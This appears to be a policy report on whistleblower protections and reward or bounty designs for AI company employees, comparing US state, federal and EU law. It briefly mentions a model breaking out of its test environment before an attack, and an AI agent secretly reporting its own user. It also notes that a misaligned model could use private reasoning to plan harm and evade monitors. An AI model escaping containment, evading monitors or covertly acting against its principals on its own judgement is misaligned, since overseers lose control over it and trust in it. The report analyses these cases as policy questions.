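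From 2028 Illinois will also require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, a requirement that California dropped. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departure from the act's requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor could compare the evaluation records with the release records even if no employee had noticed a mismatch. But the audit happens only once a year, and a developer may release several models in that time.

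Illinois already had a broader law covering all employees in the state. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it protects anyone who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The new AI act amends this law to also protect good-faith reports of violations of the act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

New York's existing law also covers dangers that break no law. LawAI says it protects contractors as well as employees, and that a significant danger to even one person can qualify. In September 2026 the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential online portal. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, she can use the state's data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and her general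 powers to protect New Yorkers. The RAISE Act, which will make large developers disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is a clearer violation for an employee to report than an untested model.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Besides employees, it can protect contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, job applicants and former workers who learned of a breach through work, as well as colleagues who help them report it. The person reporting must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time. The directive expressly covers "reasonable suspicions" about breaches that have happened or very probably will, so an evaluator with one piece of the evidence has a stronger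 claim to protection than in California.

The directive also shields people from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. This protection matters for someone who has to collect records from several teams. The California and Illinois AI acts protect reporting but do not mention the search for information that leads to a report.

The directive requires the recipient to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from AIWI (Ganz and Koch, 2026). Ganz and Koch argue that deadlines matter because the belief that nobody will act deters people from reporting more than anything else does.

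The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, several months before the directive's protections applied to the AI Act. The directive works through EU members' national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about her employer, but she would probably still depend on California law to keep her job.

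### Bills in Congress

Federal whistleblower laws for private companies cover particular industries or subjects, such as railways and food safety, and none was written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

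In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass a defence bill. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

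Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability or an "AI violation". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would cover reports to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress.

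Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that both parts of that definition leave gaps. The first covers only federal law, although nearly all the new duties on AI developers come from the states. The second requires the employee to show both that the danger existed and that the company failed to respond appropriately. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any response, however superficial.

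Compartmentalisation makes the second requirement even harder to meet. An evaluator may see that a model gives dangerous help but be unable to judge the company's response, because a separate team is working on safeguards that she has no clearance to discuss. A company that kept its response secret from her would also weaken her claim to protection.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each company regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

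The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This could affect employees even if state whistleblower protections stayed in place. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports that a developer broke its safety framework because SB 53 makes that breach unlawful. If a federal law removed the developer's duty without creating an equivalent one, the employee would have nothing unlawful to report. The draft is early and is one of several competing proposals, so its effect on any particular employee is still uncertain.

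### Reporting a danger when no law was broken

Congress borrowed the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees and which courts have interpreted for about three decades. The phrase helps people who can see that something is dangerous but cannot name a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether she could have warned the government safely under current law, because she would have been describing a risk rather than a violation.

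This standard lets an employee report the facts that alarm her and leave the legal questions to the authorities. Without it, she would first have to find the right statute, check that it applies to her company and decide whether the conduct breached it.

The standard is less useful for the violations that are hardest to detect. An engineer who finds that a model skipped its tests can show that the company broke a promise, but she may be unable to describe any specific danger without the test results. An evaluator with alarming results can describe a danger but may be unable to show that the company broke a promise. A law like New York's covers both employees because it protects reports of either violations or dangers.

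The main argument for a narrower law is that it would protect trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could steal a rival's secrets by hiring an employee who had access to them. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Disclosing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

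A broad standard may also attract weak reports. In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, employees made more false accusations when they only had to claim they believed an accusation to be protected. LawAI sees an advantage in limiting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees, who are likely to be the best informed. But that limit also excludes a deployment or training engineer who happens to know the missing fact.

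The trade secret argument is strongest against public disclosure. A confidential report to an official reveals nothing to competitors if the office keeps it secure, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers could limit a broad standard to these confidential reports. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person who reports a danger without suspecting a violation lacks that immunity, so she may have to leave out the technical details that would make her warning convincing.

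### The texts compared

| Text | Whom it protects | What the person must believe | Is partial knowledge enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe that the developer violated the act or poses a danger from a catastrophic risk | Yes, if the belief is reasonable. Good faith is enough for the internal channel. |
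| California, section 1102.5 | All employees, but not contractors | Reasonable cause to believe that someone violated a law | Yes, if the facts she has reasonably suggest a violation |
| Illinois, AI act (from January 2027) | The same group as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 |
| Illinois, general law | All employees | Good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger or, from January 2027, in a violation of the AI act | Yes, on the most lenient standard in the table |
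| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Reasonable belief in a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger | Yes, if the belief is reasonable |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information about a breach is true | Yes. It expressly covers reasonable suspicions. |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Reasonable belief in a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Only in part. For a danger, she also needs to know about the company's response. |

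### An engineer who finds an untested release

Suppose the hypothetical company is based in San Francisco and large enough for every part of SB 53 to apply. In its framework, the company promises to run a full set of tests on the exact version it releases. An engineer who keeps the servers running, and is not on the safety team, has access to the evaluation records. She sees that they contain no test results for the version that customers are using.

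SB 53's whistleblower chapter probably does not protect her, because her job is not to manage the risk of safety incidents. If she also defended the servers against intruders, she might qualify under the broad reading.

Section 1102.5 does protect her if she tells the Attorney General, her manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, because she has good reason to believe that the company broke its framework, and SB 53 makes that unlawful. She may have found other violations. A large developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a summary of its risk assessments and may not make materially false statements about following its framework. If the company presented the March results as results for the version it released in May, she can check that statement against the records.

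California also makes retaliation easier to prove. If a company dismisses an employee within 90 days of her report, the law presumes the report was the reason unless the company shows otherwise.

Her position would be different elsewhere:

- In a New York office, she could report a violation of law, but the RAISE Act is not yet in force. She would have difficulty describing a specific danger from a model that nobody has tested.
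- In Illinois, the AI act would not protect her today, and its framework duty begins only in 2028. The general law would protect her if she believed in good faith that the untested model was a substantial and specific danger.
- In Paris, the EU directive would protect her if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them.
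- If the federal bill had passed, it might not help her. The broken framework would be a matter of state law, although a false public claim about testing might also break the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

Section 1102.5 would not protect a contractor who found the same thing in San Francisco, unless a court treated her as an employee. Staff of an outside evaluation group would be in an even weaker position, because the developer neither employs them nor contracts with them individually. Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill would also exclude them, even though they may be the first to learn that a developer has reported only its favourable results.

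If the framework had promised new tests only after a "substantial" increase in abilities, the engineer would not have to prove that the increase was substantial, but she would need a reason to think so. The company could argue that she had none. Clear wording in the framework therefore helps employees recognise violations and also protects those who report them.

Now suppose she cannot open the evaluation records and has only heard that testing ended in March. Until she has both facts, her protection is less certain. A court might find that a rumour did not give her reasonable cause. She could report a good-faith suspicion through SB 53's anonymous channel, but the company only has to offer it to covered employees. She could ask a friend on the evaluation team for the version number, but the friend has no authority over her or power to investigate, so the question might not count as a protected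 report. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against someone whom the employer believes may report a violation, which could help if her manager found out about the question and took it as a sign that she might report one.

### Limits on confidentiality agreements

A law that protects whistleblowers may have little effect on an employee who thinks she has signed away her right to report. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whistleblower protections in a March 2026 report. According to Sayidali and colleagues' summary of that report, broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know this.

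SB 53 forbids developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. For other employees, the older law prohibits any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents such reports, but it doesn't mention contracts. When the draft of SB 53 used the same words, the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would probably not cover an agreement negotiated with one person. A standard form that every new employee signs would more plausibly count as a policy. The engineer in the example may therefore have weaker protection against a gag clause than a colleague on the safety team.

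Grassley's bill would stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against people who have made protected reports. It would also let employees take a retaliation claim to court even if they had agreed to private arbitration. The bill gives less help to someone who is still deciding whether to report, since she may expect a lawsuit that she would win but could not afford to fight.

Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, a company breaks the law by imposing an agreement that impedes people from going to the SEC, even if nobody was silenced. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar rule for AI. Investigators could then find violations by reading contracts, without waiting for a whistleblower.

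### What companies publish

A company's own policy may protect people the law doesn't cover, but outsiders can seldom read it. AIWI compared six developers and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral had disclosed little more than that a policy existed. No developer had published results from its policy, such as the number of reports it received or the share of reporters who later left the company.

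The Future of Life Institute asked developers in 2025 what their whistleblowing policies covered. xAI listed only violations of law. OpenAI also included breaches of its safety framework, safety concerns that break no specific policy, and pressure to suppress concerns. Anthropic and Google DeepMind listed all of these, plus misleading statements to outsiders. Two companies said they protected research partners and suppliers with access to their systems, whom SB 53 does not cover. Outsiders cannot check most of these answers against the policies.

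All four companies said that their investigators could open a case without management's approval and bring in outside experts. At least two said that investigators could consult the company's own AI specialists in confidence. But the 16 questions did not cover whether investigators could see every team's records, and no company volunteered that they could. An investigator who receives a report about a mismatched checkpoint needs both the evaluation records and the release records. Without access to both, she could not verify the report any more than the employee who sent it could.

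### AIWI's recommendations

AIWI wants lawmakers to protect reports of danger whatever the cause. It also wants them to cover anyone who has access to a non-public model under a written agreement, including outside evaluators. Ganz and Koch also want explicit protection for warnings made as part of normal work. Otherwise, a company could argue that an evaluator who reported a dangerous result was only doing her job. They add that the agencies receiving reports need technical experts who can understand them.

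Other proposals address what employees risk losing by reporting. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in shares. The federal bill offers double back pay but does not mention shares. If a court left shares out, an engineer who spent a year out of work would receive about $557,000, which only replaces the lost pay. If the court included them, the engineer would receive about $1.1 million. Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting the immigration status of employees on work visas and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000.

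AIWI's two documents, both from July 2026, differ on whether to protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect it when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, who contributed to both documents, advise against proposing such protection in the United States because it has no precedent there.

### No rewards for reporting AI violations

None of the AI laws and bills described here offers a reward for reporting. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the person who reported the violation gets no share. Illinois pays its penalties into a fund that the Attorney General's office uses. Grassley's bill offers no financial incentive, according to Legal 500. California's $10,000 penalty for retaliation can go to the employee, but as compensation for being punished rather than as a reward for the information.

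An employee of an AI developer can earn a reward for reporting a safety violation only if it also breaks an older law. A report that a developer misled investors about its safety tests might qualify under the SEC's whistleblower programme, and a developer that made false claims to win payment from the government might face a suit under the False Claims Act. An engineer who reported an untested checkpoint would earn nothing if it harmed nobody and the developer misled neither investors nor a government customer.

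## Reward and bounty designs for AI developers

Legislators who want more reports of untested releases could copy the SEC's rewards, let anyone claim a bounty, or spend the money helping employees find out what other teams have done. A good design either makes people who understand a violation more willing to report it or helps someone see a violation that nobody has noticed, but few designs do both. Nobody has measured how often an AI employee's tip would succeed or what she would lose by reporting, so the numbers in the worked examples here are illustrative.

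### A percentage of the sanction

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the sanction, as the SEC does (10 to 30%). They suggest a higher share for AI unless the sanctions are very large, because employees may give up lucrative careers in a close-knit industry. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in their sample had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the recommendation is based mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. They know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical.

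A share of California's current penalties would be too small to matter much. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so a 10 to 30% share would be $100,000 to $300,000. That is at most about six and a half months' pay at the $557,000 a year that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic's engineers. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, an engineer would get nothing for reporting a single violation, because the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million.

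Suppose an engineer who reports a violation has a 60% chance of retaliation that would cost her two years' pay, and her tip has a 20% chance of success. Her expected cost is about $668,000, so the reward must reach about $3.3 million to make reporting worthwhile. If she receives 30% of the sanction, the sanction must reach about $11 million. The table shows how much these amounts change when one assumption changes.

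| Assumptions | Expected cost | Reward needed | Sanction needed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% risk of losing two years' pay, 20% chance of success | $668,000 | $3.3 million | $11 million |
| The same, with a 50% chance of success | $668,000 | $1.3 million | $4.5 million |
| The same, with a 10% chance of success | $668,000 | $6.7 million | $22 million |
| 25% risk of losing two years' pay, 20% chance of success | $279,000 | $1.4 million | $4.6 million |
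| 60% risk of losing two years' pay and $1.7 million of shares, 20% chance of success | $1.7 million | $8.4 million | $28 million |

The 60% is the retaliation rate in Beri and Baker's sample, counting harassment as retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed only 20 to 30% of the sample, so the fourth row uses a lower risk. The shares in the last row match the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose at OpenAI, which OnLabor, a labour law blog, puts at about $1.7 million. Two years' pay is a guess, and individual outcomes vary widely. Of the six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI followed, one still works for the company concerned, and another was legally vindicated but cannot find work.

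Raising the chance of success from 20% to 50% lowers the necessary reward by $2 million. An engineer who can attach both the evaluation record and the release record is far more likely to succeed than one who can attach only one of them, so wider access to records also lowers the necessary reward.

European fines could support rewards of this size. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in turnover, the maximum is $150 million, and the $11 million sanction in the example would be about 0.2% of turnover. But the EU offers no rewards, and actual fines may be far below the maximum. California would have to raise its penalties before it could offer rewards this large as a percentage of them, since a reward larger than the penalty would encourage people to stage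 violations.

The lack of detailed federal rules is another obstacle. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, explains that Congress typically creates awards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such standards. A developer would need a regulator's permission to train a very large model, and would then have to meet a list of specific requirements before deploying it. The proposal includes rewards for employees, partly because a regulator would struggle to detect unauthorised use of a model inside the company. Employees could also check the company's conduct against that list more easily than against a vague framework.

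Employees still could not count on being paid. The SEC paid whistleblowers nearly $600 million in 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, and $255 million in 2024. In 2025 it paid only $60 million, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise. A few very large awards can make up most of a year's total, so the fall does not prove that the programme has become less generous. But an award always depends on the agency bringing a case, which employees do not control.

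### Bounties backed by insurance

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical scheme, the fine-insured bounty. The law sets a fine for each offence, and whoever proves the offence collects a bounty from the fine. Potential offenders must carry insurance that covers the fine, and insurers can charge risky customers more or demand precautions. Some of Hanson's readers want to use the scheme against dangerous AI development. Employees, rivals and outside researchers could all claim the bounty.

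The insurance could help someone detect a violation. Suppose the fine for releasing an untested version is $50 million, and an insurer thinks each release has a 2% chance of incurring it. The insurer must charge at least $1 million per release. If the company lets the insurer check that the tested and released versions match, and this cuts the risk to 0.2%, the premium could fall to about $100,000. Saving $900,000 per release would give the company a reason to have the versions compared, even if no employee had thought of doing so.

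Insurers have no long record of AI violations from which to calculate premiums, so they might refuse coverage or misprice it. They would also need access to sensitive records. Outside bounty hunters would have even less information than insurers, so they might pay employees for it. A hunter who bought one fact from an evaluator and another from a training engineer could combine them, but spies could buy information in the same market.

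*The Catches*, from Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the scheme, discusses the risk that a bounty hunter will accept a bribe to keep quiet. If a developer faces a $50 million fine and the hunter can claim $10 million of it, the developer can offer him $15 million for his silence. Both gain, and the violation continues. A bounty of $45 million would leave much less room for such a deal. Bribery also becomes harder when more people know about the violation. A developer that paid $15 million to each of 12 informed employees would spend $180 million to avoid a $50 million fine.

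The website's answer to false claims is that hunters collect nothing without proof. That deters people who have to work for each claim, but Schneier on Security warns that people who run bounty claims as a business could use AI to produce more tips. On false tips in general, Beri and Baker argue that they harm compliance only if they succeed. They also cite criticism that the SEC has had only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI regulator could reduce this work by paying bounties only for claims it can check quickly, such as a missing test result or two version numbers that should match but don't.

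Large bounties may also tempt an employee to let a violation grow before she reports it. Competition for the bounty makes waiting risky. If 11 colleagues also know, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting while she waits, there is a 43% chance that someone else claims it first. A sole witness does not face this risk. The regulator could reduce an employee's share for each week she delays, using the company's access logs to estimate when she learned the facts. It could also pay a fixed sum for a warning that stops an untested release, so that she could earn something without waiting for the violation to happen.

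Under a winner-takes-all bounty worth millions, colleagues might stop answering one another's questions. Most insiders who received SEC awards had raised their concern internally first, which is somewhat reassuring, but many of them probably already understood the wrongdoing. An evaluator who has only a suspicion needs her colleagues' help, and each question she asks gives them information they could use to claim the bounty themselves.

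Extinction Bounties focuses more on the risk to useful research. If fines are huge and the rules unclear, researchers may avoid legitimate work, including safety work. A team that trains a small model to deceive people, to learn how to detect deception, might look like an offender to a bounty hunter. This is another reason to limit bounties to violations of precisely defined duties.

Bounties also give inspectors little income when violations are rare. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which private regulators oversee AI companies. It compares bounties for catching unsafe companies with a standing payment that the government withdraws if it discovers wrongdoing the regulator should have prevented. If an inspector's clients commit one violation every five years and the bounty is $1 million, the inspector earns $200,000 a year on average and would lose money on checks that cost $1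 million a year. A standing payment could cover those checks, but the government could withdraw it for a missed violation only if someone else, such as an employee, revealed the violation. *Certified Safe* says there are probably too few developers to support a competitive market of private regulators, and that their models are too sensitive to share with small firms.

### Rewards for part of the story

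Most rewards go to people who can prove a violation. An employee who has only part of the proof needs a way to contribute it without bearing all the risk alone.

An information escrow is a third party that holds reports sealed until a set condition is met. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012), using sexual harassment as an example. A victim could deposit a complaint that the escrow agent would forward only if someone else complained about the same person, so neither would have to accuse him alone. Psst.org, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in technology, similarly lets workers store their concerns in a digital safe and looks for matches among them.

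An escrow helps most when many people know about a violation. Suppose each informed employee has a 50% chance of recognising it. Those who do have a 10% chance of reporting it directly and a 40% chance of depositing a sealed report, because a deposit carries less risk. If 12 employees are informed, the chance of a match (at least two deposits) is 73%, compared with a 46% chance of at least one direct report. If only two are informed, the escrow does worse, with a 4% chance of a match compared with a 10% chance of a direct report. A sole witness would never find a match. Depositors should therefore be able to have their reports forwarded after a month even without a match.

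Reports of a mismatch are also hard to connect when each employee knows only half of it, because the two reports do not look alike. The evaluator might write that she tested a checkpoint in March, and the training engineer might write that training ended in April. Software that searched for similar complaints would not link the two. A standard form with fields for the model's name, the version's hash and the relevant dates would reveal the connection, but only if something prompted both employees to fill it in.

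An escrow with detailed reports from every developer would also attract spies. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), issued with Psst.org, argues that well-designed protections can avoid exposing trade secrets. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a designated government office or hotline as one way to protect trade secrets. An escrow for detecting mismatched versions could store just hashes and dates, which reveal nothing about how a model works.

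Sharing a reward can encourage people to combine what they know. Suppose the evaluator's evidence has a 5% chance of success alone and a 50% chance when combined with the training engineer's. With a reward of $3.3 million, the evaluator can expect an average of $167,000 from reporting alone, or about $835,000 from half of a joint reward. Only the joint report would cover her expected cost of $668,000. If a third person claimed an equal share, each share would be worth about $557,000 and none of them would gain by reporting. A regulator would need either a larger reward for groups or a rule that only people who add a necessary fact can share it. The companies' agreements would also have to let the two employees talk.

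Regulators could also pay for leads, which are worth checking but prove nothing on their own. The payments could be much smaller if the leads were truly anonymous. Suppose anonymity cut the risk of retaliation from 60% to 1%. An engineer whose lead had a 10% chance of being right would then need a reward of about $111,000 if it proved correct. If 200 such leads arrived and each cost $1,000 to check, the regulator would spend about $2.4 million to find 20 violations, less than the single $3.3 million reward in the earlier example. Almost all of the savings come from anonymity, which a regulator cannot provide if only one person could have known the information.

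### Advice before a report

An insider with the right facts may still be unsure what those facts mean. AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the free question service that OAISIS launched in December 2024, tries to help such people. The insider uses Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to send a question that contains no confidential details. AIWI and the insider refine the question and choose independent experts together. AIWI then passes on the experts' answers and any further questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

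AIWI illustrates the process with Tom, an invented employee whose company does not publish its evaluations. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. After a call with AIWI, he asks instead what a lab should consider when deciding whether to publish its results, and what other leading labs have done. Experts can answer these questions without knowing where he works. The answers arrive after about three weeks, and Tom uses them to argue within his team for a policy change.

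An evaluator at the hypothetical company could ask how much additional training a model can undergo before it should be tested again. A good answer might prompt her to find out which checkpoint the company released, but no outsider could tell her whether she had tested that checkpoint. A three-week wait may also be too long if the release is only days away. AIWI does not guarantee anonymity, a suitable expert or a correct answer.

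The service therefore improves recognition more than access. If a sole witness has a 10% chance of reporting a violation she recognises, raising her chance of recognising it from 50% to 90% would raise the chance of a report from 5% to 9%. If a reward tripled her chance of reporting what she recognises to 30%, the same improvement in recognition would raise the chance of a report from 15% to 27%.

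Beri and Baker propose that a government whistleblower office include an advice body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause. Unlike Third Opinion, it could presumably examine confidential facts. They also think stress affects whistleblowers' decisions, and cite a study in which 13 of 26 people who had reported drug companies described stress-related health problems. If insiders remain concerned after hearing from experts, AIWI offers to introduce them to specialised lawyers and help them find money for legal costs. That support makes people more willing to report, without paying them for the result.

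### Records that staff can compare

Even without a new law, a developer could show all its staff the hashes of the model versions it tested and released. It could also tell them whether the model stayed under each limit, but leave out the full evaluation results, which might describe how to get dangerous help from a model.

Open records only help if somebody chooses to look at them. Signed statements at each handover would give people the relevant facts during their normal work. The table outlines what a developer could require.

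| Handover | Who signs | What the statement contains |
|---|---|---|
| Training to evaluation | Head of training | The checkpoint's hash and whether training will continue |
| Evaluation to release | Head of evaluation | The tested version's hash, the tests completed and any tests omitted |
| Release to customers or staff | Release manager | The released version's hash and the safeguards in operation |
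| Security incident to legal staff | Head of security | What happened, when staff discovered it and when any legal deadline expires |

In the hypothetical company, the head of training would have had to tell the evaluators in March that training would continue. If he did not yet know, the different hash on the release statement would have shown the change in May. The release system could also block any version whose hash did not appear on an evaluation statement. A manager could override the block, but this would leave a record that an employee or investigator could find.

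Signed statements also make violations easier to report. If the release manager signs a false statement, anyone who knows the facts can recognise it as false without understanding the safety framework. A reward could then influence more potential reporters.

People may sign such statements without checking them. Boeing's representatives also had formal responsibilities, yet an important test result never reached the regulator. Signers should therefore attest to facts, such as a hash that a computer fills in, rather than to whether the model is "safe". Fear of punishment might also make staff vague or slow to sign, so penalties should apply only to people who knowingly sign something false. The statements pose little security risk if the company restricts access to the dates until release day.

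### Reviewers with access across teams

Some violations involve more than a mismatch between two records. To check whether a safeguard works or a test was thorough, someone may need to read code and interview several teams. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of outside review. The minimalist review covers only how the company intends to govern itself, using sources such as public documents and organisation charts, so it would not find a mismatched checkpoint. The more ambitious review adds internal reports, system documents and staff interviews, and the comprehensive one also includes technical sources, such as code and monitoring systems.

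Reviewers can also hear from employees who would not go to a regulator. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, though others may censor themselves. After the review, the company could give employees a lightly redacted version of the findings under a nondisclosure agreement. An engineer who knew of a version mismatch could then see whether the reviewers had missed it.

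Such access creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe how an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. They suggest vetting reviewers, logging every file they open, limiting each reviewer to certain systems and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. The limits must still let at least one reviewer compare records from different teams, or the review will miss the same problems the company misses.

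Even the comprehensive version happens only once a year, which is not often enough if the company releases a model every few months. Reviewers could check the handover statements at every release and leave deeper work for the annual review. Beri and Baker warn that companies might use a generous whistleblower programme as an argument against audits. Legislators should be careful about giving up such reviews in exchange for rewards, which would be a poor trade if no employee has all the facts.

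### AI systems that report violations

As AI systems do more of a developer's research, they may increasingly be able to see work across teams. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that developers train the systems they already use for other tasks to report possible misconduct through internal channels. In one of its examples, an AI agent improving a training pipeline finds that an outside account can access unreleased checkpoints. The agent traces the change in access to its own user, who has also switched off security alerts, and reports the evidence without telling him.

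An AI system needs no reward and has no career to lose, so the difficulties are its judgement and the company's control over it. The proposal includes draft instructions for the system to consider how serious the evidence is and whether the system lacks context that a person would have. For example, if an agent notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test because they were "flaky", it should first check the approvals and the replacement tests, and file no report if these explain the change.

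Even an accurate system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents examine 10,000 handovers a year, 20 of which involve a violation. If they catch 90% of the violations and wrongly report 1% of the rest, they will file 18 true reports and about 100 false ones. Reviewers could manage 118 reports if each took an hour to check, but not if each led to a month of interviews. If the agents wrongly reported only 0.1% of the harmless handovers, nearly two thirds of the reports would be true.

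Developers have reasons to be cautious about AI whistleblowing. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company treats the model's occasional whistleblowing as unintended. Anthropic advises against giving the model both powerful tools and information that could look like evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. A system that investigates its own user may need a private workspace and reasoning that the user cannot read. A misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could use that privacy to plan something harmful, so separate monitors would still need access to the workspace and the reasoning.

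These systems could also endanger human whistleblowers. If an engineer collects records from several teams to document a violation, an AI agent may mistake her for a thief, and its report could expose her to the managers she was about to accuse. A company could reduce this risk by sending such reports to a reviewer outside the management chain and telling agents which records staff may consult for safety reasons.

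An internal channel is also of limited use if senior managers are responsible for the violation. They could ignore its reports, tamper with it or train the next model to stay silent. External reports would avoid this, but a mistaken one could reveal trade secrets to outsiders. Until somebody measures how reliable these systems are, companies could start with narrow questions, such as whether the released model's hash matches that of the tested one, and send copies of the answers to an outside reviewer. This would let people see more without requiring an AI system to decide what counts as misconduct.

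### Whether safety staff should receive rewards

Evaluators and compliance staff are already paid to find problems, so rewarding them for reporting those problems can seem wasteful. A reward could also give an evaluator a reason to withhold a finding from her manager and take it to the regulator after the model is released. The SEC restricts awards to compliance and audit staff for similar reasons. Beri and Baker suggest that people who already have strong incentives to report, such as auditors, should perhaps not be equally eligible.

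Excluding safety staff from the reward would make a report less likely, however, because they are often the people who know most. In the earlier example with 12 informed employees, a reward that tripled everyone's willingness to report raised the chance of a report from 46% to 86%. If nine of the 12 work on safety and only the other three can claim the reward, the chance is 61%. At a strictly compartmentalised company, the only person with all the facts may be someone who works on safety.

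Excluding safety staff from rewards would also be odd in California, because SB 53 gives its special protections mainly to them. The state would be encouraging safety staff to report while paying only their colleagues for doing so.

A compromise would make safety staff eligible only if they had first reported the problem internally and the company had failed to act. The SEC's waiting period of 120 days is too long when a company might release a model next week. An AI programme could set the deadline at 14 days or the planned release, whichever came first, and allow an immediate external report if the danger was urgent. Staff would keep their place in the queue from the date of their internal report, so they would not lose priority by giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

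The evaluator might still write a vague warning in the hope that her manager would ignore it. To prevent this, the programme could require her internal report to name the duty at risk and the records that show the problem. If the company acted on the report, it could avoid both the violation and the sanction, and she would receive only her salary, as she would for any other problem she found.
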